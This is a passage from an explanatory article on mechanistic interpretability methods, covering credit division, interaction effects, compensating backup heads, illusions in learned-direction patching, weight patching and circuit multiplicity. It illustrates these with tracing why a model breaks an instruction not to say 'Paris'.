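The average over all orders is the Shapley value from game theory, which *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses to divide a head's importance among its queries, keys and values. Its shares always add up to the total, but it isn't the right rule for every purpose. An engineer who wants to know which single failure would disable the ban needs the first row, where A and B correctly get zero.

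Dividing credit in proportion to each contribution causes a different problem, because the shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel. In the invented table for the first Paris prompt, contributions of +2.5, −3.5 and +1.2 left "Paris" ahead by 0.2, so the proportional shares would be 1,250, −1,750 and 600 percent. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which uses a proportional rule, sets a minimum for the denominator so that credit can't grow without limit. Such cancellation is most likely in narrow violations.

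### How large interactions are in real models

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how often this matters. They compared the effect of removing a head's signal from a normal run with the effect of restoring it in a run that lacks the signal. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = effect of removal − effect of restoration

For the heads that work only together, removing one has an effect of 4 and restoring one has no effect, so the interaction is +4. For heads A and B, removing one has no effect and restoring one has an effect of 4, so the interaction is −4. An interaction of zero means the head's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the model.

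When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two measures ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation on the name-completion task was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be large only if the activations differ substantially between the two runs. This is another reason to compare "Do not say Paris." with "You may say Paris." rather than with a prompt that omits the sentence.

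The effects of replacing single heads also don't predict the effect of replacing many together. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the 26 heads in the known name-completion circuit lowered the logit difference, and also replacing the model's other 118 heads partly restored it.

Following an instruction seems to involve interactions of this kind. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on tasks such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly." They replaced the instruction with a filler token, then copied in the residual stream from the instruction's last token at one or two layers. Copying two layers often improved the right answer's rank by more than the sum of the improvements from copying each layer alone. In the smaller model, layers 3 and 7 were one such pair for the flying task.

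This may be because the early copy supplies heads that read the instruction in layers 4 to 7, while the later copy adds what the model would normally have collected by then. The statistical test used the ten pairs of layers with the largest joint effects on each task, so it shows that such pairs exist but not that they are typical. A researcher who tested one layer at a time could still have dismissed both layers in such a pair.

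Testing every pair of heads in an 8-billion-parameter model would take over half a million experiments. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found that components of the name-completion circuit that could replace each other usually sat in nearby layers, while those that had to work together usually had different functions. This suggests narrowing the search by looking for a suppressing head's substitutes in nearby layers first.

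### Compensation after an ablation

A head can also seem unimportant because other components make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

Gong and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 Small, where three heads help the model continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing all three lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing them individually.

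To find such backups, the team measured the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads. The heads whose effect grew most are the likely backups. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. Using the 16 matched random sets in place of the main heads gave 40 percent, which is worse than guessing. When the team removed the main heads and also froze the known backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57. A researcher tracing a ban can freeze later heads in the same way to keep them from hiding the loss of a suppressor.

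It is tempting to picture the backups as switching on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons gradually, with a dose λ of 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no information about truth and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. The contribution of most later units followed a straight line:

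contribution = b + γλ

A unit with b = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 after the signal is removed. The unit follows the same formula in both cases. It normally opposes the signal, and this opposition disappears when the signal does. In an ablation study, the change would look like compensation for the lost signal.

Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and the slope was negative in 52 of them. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two others, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variation depending on the model. This was an easy test, because the two new doses lay between the original three and many smooth curves would have predicted the results about as well. The findings also fit Gong's figures, in which the backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation.

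One of the opposing neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is in layer 27, the layer whose feed-forward part Rana singled out. The task is different, so this isn't direct evidence about forbidden words. But it shows that what this layer adds can be a standing response to earlier layers, in which case its contribution would vary with theirs.

The same work gives another reason to distrust zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The neutral value is 4, and a false statement moves the neuron 1 below it. Setting the neuron to zero moves it 4 below neutral, which signals "false" at four times the normal strength instead of removing the signal.

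### Learned directions that do too much

A signal may be spread over many components, so some researchers use an algorithm to search for it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in the activations so that patching along it changes the answer in the intended way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work even when the model doesn't use that direction.

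Their example is a network with three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it. If the input changes from 1 to 5, copying unit 3's value from the new run into the old one raises the output by 4, as it should. Patching along the direction that gives units 1 and 2 equal weight adds 2 to each, which also raises the output by 4 because unit 2 counts twice. This direction combines unit 1, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with unit 2, which could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

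In a trace of the Paris prompt, the first unit could be a record of the ban that a probe can detect but that doesn't affect the model's output. One suggested check is to delete the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch along the rest. In the example, this leaves only unit 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing, which reveals the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition also rules out explanations most people would accept. They attributed the practical cases to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

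Newer evidence also points to training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared patching learned directions with patching the complete state, which requires no training. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. The effects of perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole state has an effect of 2 and one direction has an effect of 6, the rest must contribute about −4. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find directions whose effects the rest of the state opposes.

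When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. The result of patching a learned direction for a ban should therefore appear next to the result of patching the whole state at the same place. If the direction has a much larger effect than the whole state, that is a warning sign, although it could look like an unusually clean result.

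### Where a signal is and where the weights produce it

Finding where a signal matters does not necessarily show where to repair the model. For each layer of GPT-J, an older open model, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared how strongly activation patching linked the layer to a fact and how well editing the layer's weights replaced that fact with a false one. Edits scored 99 percent at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every other layer except the last. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. By the same reasoning, a weight change that stops a model from saying "Paris" doesn't show that the changed weights caused the violation.

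More recent work separates the components that carry a signal while the model runs from the weights that produce it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, mainly Llama-3.2-3B. They studied six kinds of rule, such as writing in capital letters or using no commas. For each rule, they found the average difference in the tuned model's activations between prompts with and without the instruction. They then copied the weights of a single head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model and ran the same prompt. If s is the similarity between the model's activation and that average difference, the score is

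share restored = (s_patched − s_base) / (s_tuned − s_base)

They also calculated the same score after copying activations instead of weights. For the capital-letters rule, copying activations pointed to heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed mostly to neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of that performance. The early neurons had large effects in both experiments. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons' weights help produce the signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

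The evidence is weaker for the ban on commas, the one clear prohibition among the six rules. The team traced the 20 leading heads back to the neurons that supplied them and checked how many of these neurons weight patching had also found. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average overlap was 25 percent for the comma ban, the lowest of the six, compared with 51 percent for capital letters.

Weight patching can also find only what tuning changed. If a head learned to copy words before tuning and still works the same way, transplanting its weights has no effect. Weight patching would therefore miss that head, even though it might be why the model says "Paris". The two kinds of patching are best used together on a violation, because the other kind can find the head that delivers "Paris", while weight patching can show whether tuning produced the signal that should have opposed it.

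### More than one explanation can fit

More than one trace may pass all five tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

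Matching an algorithm to a network requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, they found nearly perfect matches even in untrained networks with random weights, because the mapping itself was doing the computation.

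The usual reply is to restrict the mappings, most often to linear ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained on special tasks sometimes do. But DAS also uses linear mappings and still produces inflated effects, so linearity alone is not enough protection.

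The circuit may also change with the wording of the prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between the circuits that GPT-2 Small used for different templates of one grammatical task, and suggests that finding a complete circuit may not be possible for any task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced each prompt of the name-completion task separately. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups according to which name came first. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, they varied with smaller differences in wording.

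Franco's group also found that one head in GPT-2 Small delivers the right name in both groups of prompts but relies on different information in each. If the right name is the second of the two, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. If it comes first, the head depends on more general cues about sentence structure. Finding the same head in two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model follows the same procedure in both.

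Results from a larger model are more encouraging. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instruction for a rating task in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuits found before and after the rewording shared about 75 percent of their connections. Circuits found from two halves of the original data shared 65 to 70 percent, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of prompts did.

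Circuits that look different may also compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that the method could detect a real difference, the team trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and the method distinguished them.

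*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the researcher's choices, such as the type of ablation, the measure and the size of the circuit. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but their behavior was practically uncorrelated. Anyone tracing a ban should therefore report whether the main conclusion holds with a different ablation method and a different measure.

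The most useful test across wordings is to build a circuit from each, such as "Do not say Paris" and "Never mention Paris", and run both circuits on both sets of prompts. If each circuit reproduces 90 percent of the ban's effect on its own wording and 85 percent on the other, the differences between the circuits hardly matter. If the second figure is 30 percent, the two wordings probably need separate explanations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the computation they seem to trigger before looking for circuits, because circuits found on one variant of a task often worked poorly on other variants.

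If two explanations still fit equally well, the researcher should look for a prompt for which they predict different results. For example, "My aunt likes Paris.", which mentions Paris without banning it, can distinguish a head that responds to bans from one that suppresses any repeated word.

### Is the whole effort misguided?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected more broadly in their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large models are complex systems whose behaviour people can't reduce to a few understandable mechanisms, and that years of looking for such mechanisms had produced little of practical use. They favoured studying a model's overall representations from the top down. Much of the later evidence fits their view, especially the interactions between layers and the circuits that change with the prompt.

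The objection is stronger against the hope of a complete explanation than against narrow questions, which a partial trace can settle even when the rest of the model isn't understood. Checking the compliant answers showed, without a full circuit, that Rana's attention pattern didn't explain violations. Probing and steering together can likewise show that one direction is readable but doesn't control the answer, even if they don't reveal which direction does.

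If two redundant heads each subtract 4 from the rule-breaking token's logit lead of 3, no experiment can establish which of them makes the model comply. Removing one head and then both still shows that either is enough for compliance and that the model breaks the rule only when both are missing. A researcher can report that result for the pair, with the logit differences, and leave out the percentages.
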